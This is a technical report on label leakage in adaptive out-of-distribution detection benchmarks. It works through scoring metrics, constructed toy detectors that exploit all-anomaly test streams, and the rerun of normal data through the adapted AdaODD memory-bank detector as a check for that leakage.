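# Label leakage in out-of-distribution detection benchmarks, and reevaluation on normal data as a check

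## How out-of-distribution detectors are scored, and why a detector that learns during the test is different

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), or normal, and the rest are OOD, or anomalies. A classifier trained to identify certain skin lesions will eventually receive a photograph of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and will label it as one of those lesions unless a detector rejects the photograph first. Most research separates ID from OOD inputs by class. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a picture of an apple is OOD, while a blurry picture of a bird is still normal.

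Researchers rank out-of-distribution detectors on benchmarks. For most of the field's history, detectors were fixed before the test began, but many recent ones keep learning from the test inputs. If those inputs are all anomalies, a detector can score very well by learning to reject every input. This is called label leakage, and one check for it is to run the normal data through the detector again after it has adapted. How much this check can catch depends on some details of scoring that are easy to get wrong.

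### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. Papers differ on whether a higher score means more normal or more anomalous. In this report, higher means more normal, and the detector flags any input that scores below the threshold as OOD. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. Another common score is the negative distance from the input to the most similar training examples.

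Suppose a detector produces these ten scores:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.85, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.60, the detector wrongly flags the normal input at 0.40 and wrongly accepts the anomaly at 0.85. Its false alarm rate, the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD, is one in five, or 20%. Moving the threshold tends to reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so a fair comparison of detectors needs a rule for setting it.

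The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.40. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs that scored 0.85 and 0.50, which makes FPR95 40%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 25 pairs of one ID input and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25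 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so subtracting 0.5 from all ten scores would leave it at 0.84, although a threshold left at 0.60 would then reject every input in the table.

The meaning of "false positive" in FPR depends on which class is called positive, and the field has never settled this. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each convention and some that do not say which they use. If ID is positive, a false positive is an accepted anomaly. If OOD is positive, a false positive is a flagged normal input, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. In the toy set, this means catching all five anomalies, which takes a threshold just above 0.85 and also flags the normal inputs at 0.80, 0.70 and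 0.40. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 60% under this second definition.

One widely used benchmark switched its positive class between versions. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts ID as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts OOD as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses another name, FNR@95, for the second quantity. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another swap the two definitions without comment. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines FPR@95 as the share of anomalies accepted as normal, but then explains it as a tendency to false alarms, which is the opposite error.

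The ambiguity of "FPR" matters for an adaptive detector. A detector that rejects everything has the best possible FPR if the term means the share of anomalies accepted (0%), but the worst possible if it means the share of normal data flagged (100%). In this report, FPR95 always refers to accepted anomalies, and the false alarm rate always refers to flagged normal inputs.

### The usual protocol

In the standard test, the researcher scores a large set of ID data and sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of it. The researcher then feeds in one OOD dataset, computes FPR95 and AUROC for that ID-OOD pair, and starts again with the next OOD dataset. The headline figure is usually an average over the pairs.

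Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that this treats each pair as a separate classification problem, sometimes with its own threshold, while a deployed system has one threshold for everything. Error rates at a single threshold can differ a lot between pairs. When they ran ODIN, an older detector, on CIFAR-10 with one threshold that gave 5% false alarms, it missed 4.3% of the anomalies from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN (a scene dataset) and 50.9% of those from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). These are FPR95 values in the sense used here, but they list them in their table as false negatives because they treat OOD as positive.

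*OpenOOD v1.5* is the most careful version of the protocol, especially in specifying which images may be used for training, tuning and testing. In its CIFAR-10 benchmark, the classifier trains on 50,000 images. Of the 10,000 official test images, 1,000 are used for tuning and 9,000 for testing. The anomalies come from six other datasets. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are "near-OOD" because they also show specific objects; the other four contain digits, textures and scenes and are "far-OOD". The team removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

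Researchers can tune a detector on a separate pool of 1,000 anomalous images, drawn from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories that the test does not use. Detectors that train on example outliers use a third pool of 597 classes, none of which appear in the test. These rules exist because earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the same anomalies they then tested on, and because the training outliers in the first OpenOOD shared classes with the test anomalies. According to OpenOOD v1.5, this overlap silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

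So v1.5 keeps the pools separate. It doesn't specify the order of test inputs or the ratio of normal inputs to anomalies, neither of which would make a difference for the 40 or so methods it covers.

### Frozen and adaptive detectors

Testing those detectors on one OOD dataset at a time is convenient and harmless because they are frozen. A frozen detector's score for an input depends only on that input and on things fixed before the test: the network's weights, the stored training features, and the threshold. Shuffling the test set, or adding ten times as many images of birds and trucks as there are of house numbers, doesn't change the score of any house number image.

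An adaptive detector updates its scoring rule from the unlabelled inputs it receives. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026), a paper on test-time adaptation of classifiers, writes the general step as

θₜ ← Adapt(θₜ₋₁, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current batch and θ is whatever the system adjusts. The score of an input at step t depends on θₜ, and θₜ carries traces of every earlier batch. Some methods reset after each batch. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, calls these episodic and reserves "online" for methods that accumulate. For an episodic method the order of the batches drops out, but the company an input keeps within its batch can still change its score.

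There is good reason to adapt a detector during the test, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show with a one-dimensional example in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow a narrower one centred on 2. A threshold of 1.96, chosen from normal data alone, accepts nearly half of the anomalies. Knowing roughly where the anomalies lie, one could lower the threshold to 1.35 and correctly classify 91% of the normal inputs and 90% of the anomalies. The paper gives the loss as 4% of the normal inputs, but it is closer to six points, because a one-sided threshold at 1.96 accepts 97.5% of them. Their detector, AdaODD, cut the average FPR95 on the large ImageNet benchmark from the previous best of 53.97% to 15.97%, a gain large enough to make leakage worth investigating.

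No one labels the test inputs, so the detector has to supply the labels itself. A pseudo-label is the detector's own verdict on an input, which it then treats as the truth when it updates. What it does with the pseudo-labels varies:

- It can update weights. The detector takes a training step that pushes the scores of suspected anomalies down. *TTL* (2026), a recent method for models that link images and text, leaves aside fixed lists of outlier names and trains text prompts that describe the suspected anomalies.
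- It can store features. A memory bank keeps the features of earlier inputs, and the detector compares new inputs with them; a bank of suspected anomalies is also called an OOD dictionary. The bank's growth has side effects of its own: *TINS* (2026) warns that as learned negatives pile up, the scores of ID inputs can fall simply because the bank is bigger.
- It can move the threshold, as in the bell-curve example. Some methods combine this with a bank, among them the one in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

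AdaODD keeps a memory bank of features, starting with those of the training data. A new input's score is minus its average distance to the k nearest stored features, with each distance multiplied by that feature's weight. Training features have weight 1. When the detector confidently flags a test input as out-of-distribution, it adds that input's features to the bank with a larger weight (10 in the ImageNet experiments), so later inputs near it get very low scores. When it is confident that an input is normal, it adds the features with weight 1.

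Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weights with a bank of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), using k = 1 and a threshold of −1. Extend their example to two arriving inputs, A at (2, 2) and B at (1.6, 1.6), with the ImageNet weight and no extra safety margin for entering the bank:

| Order | First verdict | Second verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A is 1.41 from (1, 1), scores −1.41: flagged, stored with weight 10 | B is 0.57 from A, scores −5.7: flagged |
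| B, then A | B is 0.85 from (1, 1), scores −0.85: accepted, stored with weight 1 | A is 0.57 from B, scores −0.57: accepted |

Reversing the order of the two inputs flips both verdicts, even with the same starting bank. A frozen version, whose bank never grows, flags A and accepts B in either order. The calculation does not depend on which input is actually an anomaly.

AUROC is also harder to interpret when a detector learns during the test. It is a comparison of ID scores with OOD scores, and it relies on one rule having produced both. If the researcher scores the normal data first and the detector then adapts while scoring the anomalies, the two sets of scores come from different rules.

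### Label leakage

The idea of leakage is older than adaptive detectors. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as introducing information about the target that should not be legitimately available. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected cases affecting 329 papers in 17 scientific fields. They describe leakage as a relationship that is an artifact of data collection, sampling or processing and is absent from the distribution the scientist makes a claim about. They also note that leakage can result from a mismatch between the test set's distribution and the one of scientific interest, which is the kind to watch for here.

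The contamination rate, π, is the share of anomalies in a test stream. In the usual protocol, every input that arrives after the threshold is fixed comes from an OOD dataset, so π = 1. The detector is given no labels, but the pseudo-label "OOD" is always correct in such a stream, and an update that makes the detector more likely to flag inputs as OOD can only improve its FPR95. Zhang and colleagues themselves worry that a model might exploit the fact that all new arrivals are OOD and "simply assign OOD labels to them". Label leakage is information about the true labels that reaches the detector through the design of the test and would be missing in use.

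Another of their experiments suggests how much true labels help. They tried a score that compares an input's distance to normal examples with its distance to anomalous ones. When they supplied real anomalies in advance, amounting to 10% of the test set, the average FPR95 over four datasets was 0.91%. When the detector had to collect the anomalous examples itself, FPR95 was 99.77% and AUROC was 0.018, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of normal and anomalous inputs in the wrong order. They attribute this to the collection starting empty and later taking in wrong guesses.

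Learning from test data can still be legitimate. A deployed detector does receive a stream of unlabelled inputs, and ignoring them would waste information. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a study of leakage risks, points out that leakage may not matter when the only goal is to do well on the data at hand. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats a method that uses extra information as belonging to a new setting, with its own benchmark and competing methods. By that standard, an adaptive detector should be compared with other adaptive detectors rather than frozen ones, and Zhang and colleagues did build adaptive versions of three older detectors for comparison.

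Any information a detector uses during the test should also be available in deployment. Past inputs meet this criterion, since any deployed system has its own. Whether the contamination rate is available depends on the application. A factory may have years of defect counts, but a driverless car has no such record for things it has never encountered. Waiting for the complete test set before giving any verdict is fine for a night's batch of medical scans, but not for a car that must decide whether to brake. Practically no application can guarantee that every input since calibration is an anomaly.

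Stretches of pure anomalies do occur in practice. If someone loads a sorting machine with the wrong product, the machine may receive nothing else for an hour, and a detector that learns to reject everything makes no mistakes during that hour. The errors begin when the right product returns and the detector keeps rejecting it. The usual protocol stops before that point. ID reevaluation and streams that mix normal inputs with anomalies are two ways to test whether the detector still accepts normal inputs.

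## Constructed examples of detectors that profit from a stream of anomalies only

A detector can do well on a stream of only anomalies without being any better at telling anomalies from normal inputs. Four small constructed examples show how. Nobody ran these detectors on real data, and the figures are calculated from the assumptions.

The researcher puts each example detector through the same three tests. In the first, the detector scores the ID data and then an all-OOD stream. In the second, run separately, the detector scores a shuffled stream that is half ID and half OOD. In the third, the detector that went through the all-OOD stream scores the ID data again.

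### Rejecting everything

One such detector gives the ID data sensible scores while the researcher sets the threshold, then scores every later input −1,000. On the all-OOD stream it accepts no anomalies, so its FPR95 is 0%. Every ID score is higher than every OOD score, so its AUROC is 1. Running the ID data again exposes the flaw, because the detector now rejects all of that data and its ID reevaluation accuracy is 0%.

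On the shuffled stream the detector flags every anomaly and every normal input, so half of its verdicts are right. AUROC computed only from scores on this stream is 0.5, because every pair of an anomaly and a normal input is tied and a tie counts as half. But the share of anomalies accepted at the original threshold is still 0%, so the detector looks perfect if a researcher reports only that share, and mixing the stream helps only if the researcher also checks the false alarm rate.

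A careless learning rule can accidentally produce a detector that rejects almost every input. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is −1.645. The detector raises the threshold by 0.01 each time it flags an input and never lowers it. After 465 flags, the threshold is at 3 and the detector rejects 99.9% of ID inputs. This happens on any stream, even one with no anomalies, because 5% of ID inputs fall below the threshold from the start. It looks like improvement only on an all-OOD stream, where every flag is correct.

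### Scores that sink with time

The next detector ignores its inputs altogether. Its score is random noise minus a constant times the elapsed time:

score = ε − 0.01 × t,

where ε comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and t counts the inputs so far. The researcher scores 1,000 ID inputs and then 1,000 anomalies. The average anomaly arrives 1,000 steps after the average ID input, so its score is about 10 points lower, and the noise rarely makes up for that. AUROC is 0.995 and FPR95 is 3.1%.

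If the researcher scores the anomalies first, AUROC is 0.005. Shuffling the anomalies and normal examples together gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, because the detector ignores its inputs.

Rerunning the ID data reveals the problem with this detector too. The clock has reached 2,000, and the scores are around −20 or lower, well below the first-pass threshold of about −9.8, so the detector rejects the ID data. Stopping the clock for the rerun makes no difference, because the scores would still be near −20. Two easy mistakes would hide the problem. Restarting the detector before the rerun would set the clock back to zero, and the detector would accept 95% of the ID data, as it did the first time. Setting a new threshold from the rerun scores would also make it accept 95%, by definition.

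Real detectors can drift like this. *AUTO* (2023) describes a detector that trains on suspected anomalies during the test, and notes that the confidence scores of all inputs fall as it trains. The detector's cut-off for suspected anomalies follows the average score of those it has already found.

Scores can also drift without any learning during the test. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured this with a simulated moon lander. They fitted eight detectors on normal flights, then tested them on flights of up to 500 steps with a fault introduced at step 166, so every anomalous step in a flight came after every normal one. As a control, they labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous in flights that had no fault. On these flights, a detector that measures how fast nearby flight paths diverge got an AUROC of 0.812. Five others got between 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining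 two got below 0.5, which means their anomaly scores tended to fall during a flight.

Mittag and colleagues then compared each step of a faulty flight with the same step of a fault-free flight, which removes elapsed time as a cue, much as shuffling does. The path-divergence detector's average AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.539. The best detector's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its score did not depend on elapsed time.

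On some older benchmarks, an even simpler detector can score well by using only a point's position in the recording. According to *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), many anomalies in a widely used Yahoo collection come near the end of the recording, plausibly because many systems run until they fail. An algorithm that just labels the last point as an anomaly therefore has an excellent chance of being right.

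### Averaging recent scores

The third detector does use its inputs, but it barely separates ID from OOD. Its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for ID inputs and −0.2 for OOD inputs. A random ID input outscores a random OOD input with probability Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.556, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A frozen detector that thresholds these scores at −0.1, halfway between the means, is right 54.0% of the time.

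Suppose the detector instead judges each input by the average of the last 400 scores, including the newest. Averaging 400 independent scores reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.05. In a pure stream, the average is centred on 0 or −0.2, and the cut at −0.1 is two standard deviations from either. The detector is therefore right Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% of the time once its window is full.

| | Judging single inputs | Averaging the last 400 |
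|---|---|---|
| AUROC, pure ID stream against pure OOD stream | 0.556 | 0.998 |
| Correct verdicts on a pure stream, averaged over the two kinds | 54.0% | 97.7% |
| Correct verdicts on a shuffled half-and-half stream | 54.0% | 50.2% |

On the shuffled stream, the window always holds a mixture, so its average stays around −0.1 whatever the newest input is. That input makes up only 1/400 of the average, which accounts for the last 0.2%. The window detector does worse here than the frozen one. On pure streams, it was effectively detecting which kind of stream it was in, which is a much easier task.

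Whether the ID rerun exposes this depends on a choice researchers may not think to report. Suppose the detector has just finished the all-OOD stream, so all 400 stored scores come from anomalies.

If the researcher freezes the stored scores and adds each ID input to them one at a time, the average stays near −0.2 and the detector rejects almost everything. ID reevaluation accuracy is close to 0%. (There is a 2.3% chance that the stored average happened to lie above the cut, in which case the detector accepts almost everything.)

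If the detector keeps adapting during the rerun, ID scores replace the old ones in its window. The average passes −0.1 after about 200 inputs, and after 400 the window holds only ID scores. Over a rerun of 10,000 inputs, the detector accepts about 95.8%, slightly more than the 95% most detectors start with, so it passes the check. A rerun of 1,000 inputs would give 78.6%, because the transition takes up a larger share of it. The detector can pass because ID data run on its own is also a pure stream, with a contamination rate of 0 instead of 1, which the window detector can infer just as easily.

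A stronger form of the same trick appears in research on models that learn from labelled streams. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind classifier" that never sees the images and predicts the most common of the last few labels. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, copying the previous label was right 50% of the time, against 0.01% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to nearly random when they tested the classifier on images further ahead in the stream, where recent labels were no longer a clue. This classifier receives the true labels of past inputs, whereas the window detector has only its own scores.

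Hammoud and colleagues also built a network that learns only from the newest data. It predicted the next landmarks with 82% accuracy but reached only 5% on held-out images covering the whole stream so far. Testing on earlier data after adaptation is that field's closest equivalent to ID reevaluation, and here it revealed the failure.

The task in the Electricity dataset, a standard test for adaptive classifiers, is to predict whether the price of electricity in New South Wales will go up or down. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) found that repeating the previous label is right 85% of the time, but would be right only 51% of the time if the labels were independent. A classifier that restarts at random moments becomes more accurate when it restarts more often, because it then relies on more recent data. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream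 Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), repeating the previous label scored 85.33%, while an adaptive classifier with a proper change detector scored 81.23%.

A detector can legitimately use the order of a stream if that order will also be present in deployment. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) deliberately uses order and tests its method on both "sticky" and random streams. The method added 3.73 points on average to a set of existing methods on the stickiest streams and made almost no difference on random ones (−0.15 points). The window detector would work well for a machine that receives one kind of input for hours but poorly for one that receives a single anomaly among thousands of normal inputs, and a test on pure streams wouldn't reveal this difference.

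### Moving a threshold between two bell curves

The last example is the pair of bell curves that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate adaptation. Normal inputs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies are centred on 2, so the detector flags inputs above a cut. Zhang and colleagues give the spread of the anomalies as 1/2 without saying whether this is a standard deviation or a variance. Only a standard deviation fits their result that a cut at 1.35 catches 90% of the anomalies; with a variance of 1/2, it would catch 82%.

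| | Cut at 1.96 | Cut at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs accepted | Φ(1.96) = 97.5% | Φ(1.35) = 91.1% |
| OOD inputs accepted | Φ(−0.08) = 46.8% | Φ(−1.30) = 9.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.96 to 1.35 catches 37 more anomalies in every hundred and raises the false alarm rate by 6.4 points, from 2.5% to 8.9%. The paper reports an increase of only 4 points because it counts both tails at the first threshold (95% of normal inputs lie between −1.96 and 1.96) but one tail at the second (91% lie below 1.35). Counting both tails at both thresholds would give an even larger increase, since only 82.3% of normal inputs lie between −1.35 and 1.35.

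Whether the move is worth it depends on what is in the stream:

| Anomalies in the stream | Wrong verdicts, cut at 1.96 | Wrong verdicts, cut at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ID data again) | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| 50%, shuffled | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 46.8% | 9.7% |

The lower cut makes fewer errors whenever anomalies make up more than about 15% of the stream. On the half-and-half stream the improvement is real, and shuffling does nothing to remove it. With 1% anomalies, the same move triples the errors. (A plain count of errors is a poor goal when anomalies are that rare, as accepting every input would then be wrong only 1% of the time.)

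On an all-OOD stream there is no reason to stop lowering the cut at 1.35. A cut at 1 catches 97.7% of the anomalies, and a cut at 0 catches practically all of them. The ID rerun shows how much normal data the detector rejects, provided the cut stays where the all-OOD stream left it. The detector accepts 91.1% of normal data with the cut at 1.35 and 50% with the cut at 0. Detectors that ignore their inputs simply pass or fail the rerun, but for this one someone has to decide whether losing 6.4 points of normal data is acceptable, which requires some idea of how common anomalies will be.

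### A moved threshold and a better ranking

Moving the cut does not change the order of the inputs, so AUROC in the two-bell-curve example is Φ(2/√1.25) ≈ 0.963 both before and after the move. FPR95 doesn't change either if the researcher computes it as defined. The cut that accepts 95% of normal inputs is at 1.645, and it accepts 23.9% of the anomalies wherever the detector's own cut is. The drop from 46.8% to 9.7% is between two operating points of the same detector, one that accepts 97.5% of normal inputs and one that accepts 91.1%, so the second number should not be called FPR95.

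Knowledge of the anomalies could hardly have improved the ranking in this example. The best possible ranking uses the ratio of the two densities, and up to a value of 2.67 it puts the inputs in the same order as before. Only 0.4% of normal inputs lie above that point, so even perfect knowledge of both densities would raise AUROC by less than 0.004. Nearly all of the detector's possible gain comes from moving the threshold. On real images, which differ from one another in thousands of ways, a detector that learns where the anomalies are may well rank inputs better.

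A good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold. The best-ranking detector in the moon-lander tests raised its alarm only when a score exceeded the highest it had given to held-out normal data. It took an average of 272 steps to react to a fault, out of the 334 that remained in the flight. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which proposes a new measure for anomaly detection, points out that an AUROC of 1 is possible even with almost no gap between normal and anomalous scores. A small drift is then enough to misplace the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that penalises poor separation for similar reasons.

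For an adaptive detector, a higher AUROC is evidence that something other than the threshold has changed, because moving the threshold doesn't affect AUROC. On the large ImageNet benchmark, AdaODD, the memory-bank detector, had an average AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.850 for its frozen counterpart. The increase could come from a better ranking, or from scores that fell between the scoring of the ID data and the scoring of the anomalies, as in the clock example. Scoring the ID data again after adaptation helps to separate these explanations.

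### How the mix of the stream reaches a detector

In all these examples except the clock, the detector gains by using the share of anomalies in the stream, whether or not anyone intended it to. The clock gains from the order of scoring. Someone can give a detector the share, the detector can estimate it from the stream, or its design can assume a value.

Anomaly detectors are commonly given the proportion of anomalies in the test set, often openly. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) describes an "intuitive" way to set the threshold, which is to flag exactly that proportion of inputs. On an all-OOD test set, this rule flags everything. The paper instead recommends choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a combined measure of missed anomalies and false alarms that requires the true labels to compute.

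A researcher can also give the detector actual anomalies. In the two-bell-curve example, Zhang and colleagues put known anomalies into the detector's memory before the test, each with 100 times the weight of a normal point. The error they report fell sharply after only a few. This is a fair way to illustrate the value of the information, but it doesn't show that a detector could have obtained it alone. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers on streams where some classes dominate, gives one version of its method the true class mix of each stretch of the stream and appropriately labels the result as a reference only.

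A detector can infer the share of anomalies from the distribution of recent scores. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as normal. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) estimates a range of plausible shares and states that a wrong estimate makes the verdicts worse. Such inference is legitimate in principle because a deployed detector can do it too. However, the window detector also infers the mix, and it succeeds only if streams stay pure for long stretches.

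Assumptions are harder to spot because they may appear in a single line of the method. *AUTO* describes its stream as a mixture in which the share of normal inputs is at least 0 but strictly less than 1. Read literally, this allows a stream of only anomalies but excludes one of only normal data. Fitting two groups to the scores also assumes that both are present. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits every batch into suspected normal inputs and suspected anomalies at the cut that best separates two groups of scores. Each batch in its main tests contains 100 normal inputs and 100 anomalies. If the scores instead come from a single bell curve, the splitting rule cuts it down the middle.

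Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* that their detector tended to flag many normal inputs when the stream contained no anomalies, so they fed it random noise during adaptation so that it always had something to reject. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a related failure in detectors that add a fixed fraction of each batch to their store of suspected anomalies. When a batch contains only normal data, such a detector stores normal inputs as anomalies.

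A small calculation with the same two bell curves shows why the detector's route matters. The detector collects a large batch and flags the highest values in it. One version knows the true share of anomalies in each batch and flags exactly that share, while the other always flags half the batch.

| Stream | Correct verdicts if told the true share | Correct verdicts if it always flags half |
|---|---|---|
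| All OOD | 100% | 50% |
| Half and half, shuffled | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| ID data again | 100% | 50% |

The detector that always flags half of its inputs fails the ID rerun and would do badly on the usual all-OOD test, but it does very well on the half-and-half stream, where half the inputs are in fact anomalies. Shuffling the stream removes the information in the order of the inputs but doesn't change the share of anomalies. The detector that is given this share passes every test, including the ID rerun, as long as someone updates the number for each test. To catch both detectors, a researcher has to vary the share of anomalies without giving them the new value.

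According to *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026), earlier benchmarks for classifiers that adapt at test time to data with unknown classes fixed the share of anomalies at 50% in every batch. When the paper varied this share, the results of existing methods were highly sensitive to it.

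## The reevaluation experiment: running normal data through the adapted detector

AdaODD, the memory-bank detector built by Zhang and colleagues, made its large gains on streams that held only anomalies. To check whether it had just learned to reject everything, they ran the normal data through it again after it had adapted. On the ImageNet benchmark it still accepted 93.1% of that data, compared with 95% before. This rules out the crudest kind of leakage, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain in a stream that also contains normal inputs, because AdaODD fills its memory using its own classifications.

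### How AdaODD fills its memory

AdaODD's score for an image is the negative of its average weighted distance to the k nearest features in the bank, where k is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The bank starts with the features of the training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 1.28 million for ImageNet), each scaled to length 1. These features have weight 1, while suspected anomalies are added with a larger weight κ, 5 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. The researcher sets the threshold λ so that the detector accepts 95% of a set of ID images. Since scores are never positive, λ is negative.

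The selection margin γ, which is at least 1, sets how far an image's score must be from λ before the detector stores the image. The detector stores images that score below γλ as suspected anomalies and images that score above λ/γ as normal. With λ = −1 and γ = 1.5, these cutoffs are −1.5 and −0.67. With γ = 1, it stores almost every image. With γ = ∞, it stores none, so AdaODD becomes a frozen detector, which is a convenient baseline. Zhang and colleagues used 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for ImageNet, where a margin above 1.5 would have kept every anomaly out of the bank.

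The score comes from a likelihood. Suppose the probability of finding a normal input at x, given a stored point xᵢ, is proportional to exp(−a‖x − xᵢ‖) if xᵢ comes from the training data and to exp(−b‖x − xᵢ‖) if it is a suspected anomaly, with b larger than a. Summing the logarithms over the neighbours gives the negative of a weighted sum of distances, where κ = b/a is the weight on suspected anomalies relative to training points. A suspected anomaly therefore counts as weak evidence that the area around it is normal, and never as evidence that the area is abnormal.

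When the detector stores an anomaly, later anomalies of the same kind gain a close neighbour, which by itself makes them look more normal. The large weight κ has to offset this. If the stored anomaly is at distance d from a new image and replaces a training vector at distance D, the new image's score falls only if κd is greater than D. With κ = 10 that will usually hold, but it fails for near-duplicates. For example, if a camera is stuck on one anomalous frame whose 1,000 neighbours are all 20% beyond the threshold distance, each stored copy replaces one of those neighbours with one at distance zero, and the detector accepts the frame after 167 copies.

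The weight can also make the detector reject normal images. If a normal image's 1,000 neighbours all lie at 80% of the threshold distance, the weighted average passes the threshold once 28 of them are suspected anomalies with weight 10, and the detector rejects the image. Adaptation is safe for normal data only as long as suspected anomalies remain outside its neighbourhoods.

### Results on the anomalies

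On CIFAR-10, AdaODD had an average FPR95 of 7.24% over five OOD datasets, compared with 30.77% for the best frozen detector tested, which also uses nearest neighbours. With a classifier trained to pull images of the same class together, the average fell from 11.07% to 5.51%. The improvement was smaller on four datasets that Zhang and colleagues chose because they were difficult (29.11% to 20.52%), and smallest when the anomalies came from CIFAR-100, whose images look most like the normal ones (38.83% to 34.73%).

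On ImageNet, replacing the ResNet-50 with a stronger network, a vision transformer, lowered the frozen nearest-neighbour detector's average FPR95 from 53.97% to 38.01%. AdaODD's average hardly changed (15.97% and 16.11%). AdaODD improved on three of the four OOD datasets, but its FPR95 on Textures rose from 7.13% to 24.01%.

Zhang and colleagues also built three competitors that retrain the network's weights whenever they detect an anomaly. Averaged over four of the CIFAR-10 datasets, adaptation lowered FPR95 for two of them (39.07% to 33.84%, and 25.74% to 20.76%) and raised it slightly for the third (36.84% to 38.91%). AdaODD scored 7.17% on the same four. They attribute the competitors' weaker results to noisy updates from training on one image at a time, which a memory bank avoids. So adapting to an all-OOD stream does not give every detector a low FPR95.

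### The rerun

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for running the normal data again. Heavily weighted outliers accumulate in the bank during the test and may make normal images harder to recognise. In discussing evaluation protocols, they also worry that a model could exploit the all-OOD stream. To check for both problems, they feed all the ID data to the detector after it has finished adapting and measure ID reevaluation accuracy, the share that still scores above the original λ.

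These are the averages over the four ImageNet runs, each with a different OOD dataset:

| Selection margin γ | ID reevaluation accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (nothing stored) | 95.00% | 54.32% |
| 1.2 | 94.65% | 37.81% |
| 1.1 | 94.40% | 30.16% |
| 1.0 | 93.10% | 15.97% |

(The four results behind the 93.10% actually average 93.2%, a difference too small to matter here.)

Storing the first suspected anomalies in the bank lowers FPR95 substantially for little loss of normal data. Going from no storage to γ = 1.2 loses 0.35 points of normal data and lowers FPR95 by 16.5 points. The last step, from 1.1 to 1.0, loses 1.3 points and lowers FPR95 by 14.2. That is still a good tradeoff, but the reduction per point lost is only a quarter of what it was in the first step.

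AdaODD lost less than two points on the rerun, so it had not learned to reject everything, and its scores had not sunk steadily with time. In either case it would have scored 0%.

The rerun also influenced the design, which may have been its most useful role. Zhang and colleagues compared the average, the median and the k-th of the k weighted distances, and chose the average. The k-th had the lowest FPR95 on the small benchmark, but it usually accepted fewer than 90% of the ID images on the rerun. The median accepted plenty of normal images but was poor at catching anomalies.

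The weights explain this pattern if one sorts the k weighted distances by size, which seems to be the paper's intended procedure. The k-th distance is then the largest, so a single suspected anomaly among the neighbours can multiply the score by κ. The median barely changes until about half of the neighbours are suspected anomalies. With 50 neighbours and κ = 5, one suspected anomaly at a typical distance raises the average by 8%.

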